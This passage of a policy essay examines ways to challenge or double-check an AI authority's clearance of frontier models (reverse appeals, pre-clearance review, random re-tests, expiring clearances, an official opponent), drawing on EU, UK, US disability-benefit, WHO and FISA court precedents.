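These figures may also understate how often people would challenge AI findings. A request for internal review doesn't suspend the act and rarely achieves anything, so people have little reason to file one without a serious case. A stronger right would attract more challengers. In January 2025 the UK government said that opponents had taken 58% of decisions on major infrastructure to court, and that each case took about a year and a half. Clearances of the most advanced AI models would probably be few and prominent, like decisions on airports, so a drafter should expect challenges to most of them.

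### The drift towards halting safe work

Pressure on officials can also favour refusal, the opposite of the effect of one-way appeals in patent law. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration began to review the decisions of administrative judges who awarded disability benefits unusually often, but did not give the same attention to judges who refused them unusually often. An association of the judges sued, and in 1984 a federal court in Washington concluded that judges could reasonably feel pressure to award benefits less often. The court ordered no remedy, partly because the agency had already changed the review programme.

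An AI authority might react in the same way if it feared reversal only when it cleared a model. In the earlier threshold model, if officials gave that fear as much weight as the harm from a wrongful clearance, they would start halting AI models at about a 5% chance of having reached the trigger, instead of 10%. The public would lose medicines and other benefits from safe models, and developers might leave a country with a strict authority for one that has no authority.

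This is a good argument against allowing appeals only of clearances, but hardly anyone proposes that, and developers would keep their right to appeal halts. The EU's experience also suggests that the effect is small when challengers seldom win, since the Commission kept defending its approvals for years. If challengers won often, the pressure would be greater, but they would also have found more mistakes.

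### What each limiting rule gives up

Anyone who contests a public decision in the English courts must first get permission by showing an arguable case with a realistic prospect of success. This permission stage removes weak claims cheaply, but the judge has to decide quickly on little evidence. Suppose outsiders contest 20 AI clearances, 4 of which are wrong. The judge admits 3 of the 4 good claims and 4 of the 16 weak ones, so the reviewer holds 7 full reviews instead of 20. If each review costs $1 million, the permission stage saves $13 million but leaves one dangerous model in use. The test for permission should therefore let doubtful claims through. The stage can also cause delay. Opponents of British infrastructure projects could try up to three times to get permission, and in 2025 the government moved to cut that number.

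Requiring a minimum amount of evidence filters claims similarly. Under internal review, the Commission examines each argument separately and ignores those that do not raise serious doubts. Dukarm counted 22 climate-related requests after the reform. The Commission rejected them all, but it found 8 admissible and answered their arguments. The General Court has held that once a group has raised serious doubts, the institution must examine all the relevant information on its own initiative, which makes the threshold fairer to people who cannot see the full record. For AI, requiring *new* evidence would be stricter and would exclude a challenger who had noticed an obvious flaw in the published tests.

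Short filing windows give developers certainty but make it harder for small groups to file, because they need time to find experts and money. The Commission had accepted some late requests before the 2021 reform extended the EU's deadline from six weeks to eight. Two or three weeks might be enough for AI if the authority published its main test records with the finding. Better elicitation could still reveal abilities after the deadline, so a short window works only if there is some way to reopen the case.

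A cap on the number of challenges is easy to apply, and MIRI's draft treaty has one for inspections. But a cap per challenger would restrict the most capable organisation, while a campaign could still file through ten smaller ones. Requiring everyone who contests the same clearance to join one case would limit the burden better. The challengers might then disagree about which arguments to make, and a weak lead challenger could lose a strong claim.

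The threat of paying the other side's costs discourages frivolous claims, but it discourages careful nonprofits much more than wealthy rivals. In England and Wales, an individual who loses an environmental case normally pays at most £5,000 of the other side's costs, and an organisation at most £10,000. Rules for AI trigger challenges could include similar caps for honest challengers and remove them for anyone who hid a funder, falsified evidence or filed mainly to cause delay. Reviewers would have to remove the caps sparingly, because a developer can see malice in almost any failed challenge by a critic of the industry.

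Most systems also stop people from bringing the same failed challenge again. When PAN Europe asked the Commission to review its refusal of an earlier request about additives in pesticides, the Commission replied that the procedure did not allow this. For AI, the new facts that justify another challenge should include a new elicitation method or a verified success, even if the model has not changed. The bar should also apply only to the challenger who lost. Otherwise a friend of the developer could deliberately lose a weak challenge to stop anyone else from challenging the clearance.

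Drafters can also limit which clearances outsiders may contest, and this may be the most damaging restriction. In May 2025 the EU introduced internal review for state aid, but only for approvals that follow a formal investigation. The Commission expects 12 to 18 such approvals a year and approves most subsidies without a formal investigation. It rejected the first request for review, about Dutch aid for a research reactor, because that aid had been approved without one. Under a similar AI rule, an authority could avoid any challenge by clearing a model after a brief examination.

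### Checking disability awards before payment

Reviewers can also look for wrongful clearances without waiting for an outsider to complain. Americans often appeal when they are refused disability benefits, but nobody appeals an award. Congress requires federal officials to review at least half of the awards made by state agencies before payments begin. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results of these reviews for fiscal year 2024.

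Officials reviewed about 354,500 awards and 3,700 decisions to continue existing benefits. They returned 4.1% of the awards to the states for correction and expected 1.6% to become refusals. The programme cost about $207 per review, or $74 million in total, including later appeals. The agency estimated that the programme would save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, about $12 for every dollar spent.

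State agencies made some of these awards only after a claimant asked them to reconsider a refusal. The reviewers expected 2.3% of those awards to become refusals, compared with 1.5% of initial awards. The agency uses a statistical model to pick cases for review that are likely to contain errors, so neither rate applies to awards in general. Still, the difference is a reason to review any AI clearance that an authority grants after a developer successfully appeals a halt.

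Reviewers also make mistakes. The Social Security Administration expected about 5,700 reversals, but expected only about 3,200 to stand after claimants appealed. Some claimants may have won later because of new medical evidence, but others had probably deserved the award from the start. A second check on AI clearances would also produce some wrongful halts, so developers would need a right to appeal its results.

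The design has two advantages for AI. The federal staff who check state agencies' work are not defending their own decisions, and they check it before the award takes effect. An AI authority could similarly hold back each clearance until a second team had examined it. But testing a frontier model costs far more than reading a medical file. At $1 million per test and the same 1.6% rate of changed results, the authority would spend about $62 million for each finding it changed. That would be cheap if a wrongful clearance could do billions of dollars of harm, but expensive for a trigger that guards against minor harm.

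### Four meetings about Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO) reconsidered several times whether an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 was an international emergency. Its director-general can declare one on the advice of an expert committee. The committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised that the outbreak did not meet the conditions. By the June meeting, the virus had reached Uganda. On 17 July 2019, days after a case in the large border city of Goma, the committee met again and supported a declaration. The director-general declared an emergency the same day.

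Between the first and fourth meetings, cases rose from a little over 200 to more than 2,500. Critics thought the committee had waited far too long. Its members had worried that a declaration would lead other countries to close borders and restrict trade, which would hurt the Congo and hamper the response. This concern was reasonable, but it was about the consequences of the finding, not how dangerous the outbreak was. Nobody can be sure that an earlier declaration would have saved lives, because armed attacks on health workers were also holding back the response.

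Repeated meetings at least kept the question open without anyone having to sue. But WHO's rules still favour ending an emergency over declaring one. The affected country may propose ending an emergency and argue its case before the committee, but no other country has a matching right to demand a declaration. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless it renews them, while a decision not to declare an emergency does not expire. An AI treaty could reverse this by setting the date of the next meeting whenever a model comes close to a trigger, and by letting any member state present evidence there.

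### Random re-tests, expiry dates and an official opponent

If clearances are re-tested at random, no developer can say a rival singled it out. Random re-testing works well for disability awards because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there may be only a few dozen AI clearances a year. Suppose an authority grants 30, of which 2 are wrong, and re-tests 6 at random. Even if a re-test always detects a wrong clearance, the authority has a 63% chance of missing both. With so few clearances, an authority would do better to re-test all those for the most dangerous capabilities and a random sample of the rest.

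Clearances that expire, as pesticide approvals do, are particularly useful for catching abilities that testers did not know how to elicit the first time. But an expiry date has little effect once the developer has published the model's weights, and it also gives the developer a reason to publish early.

An authority could also assign an official to argue that the trigger was met. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only the government on requests for secret surveillance. Similarly, a federal law has since 2015 provided for security-cleared outsiders to argue before that court in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. An official assigned to an AI case could read the confidential records and would have no competing product to protect.

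An official assigned to challenge the finding may argue without conviction. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone merely played devil's advocate. An authority could reduce this problem by appointing outside experts who had already criticised its tests and funding them to run their own. The opponent would also need a right to appeal, since the authority could otherwise ignore the objections and clear the model.

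| Option | Who starts the review | Main cost | Errors it catches best | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse appeal | An outside challenger | Legal fees, reviewers' time and possible delay | Flaws that outsiders can see or demonstrate | A rival files to delay a competitor |
| Check before the clearance takes effect | A second team, automatically | Another examination and a short wait | Careless tests and poor records | Managers reward the team only for finding wrongful clearances |
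| Scheduled meetings | The authority, on fixed dates | Experts' time | Findings that new facts have overtaken | Members keep postponing an unpopular decision |
| Random re-test | The authority, by lottery | A full test for each model chosen | Mistakes that nobody suspects | The authority repeats the same weak test |
| Expiring clearance | The developer, by reapplying | Regular tests of every model | Abilities that better elicitation reveals later | The authority keeps extending old clearances |
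| Official opponent | An appointed official or expert | Salaries and a testing budget | Weak reasoning in confidential records | The government appoints someone agreeable |

All the options except the reverse appeal depend on a government that wants them to work. A government that wanted to clear models quickly could shrink the random sample, postpone the next meeting or leave the opponent's post empty. Outsiders could do little about this unless they had the right to sue when the authority skipped a required check. Such cases would be relatively quick and cheap, because a judge can determine whether a test took place without deciding what the model can do.
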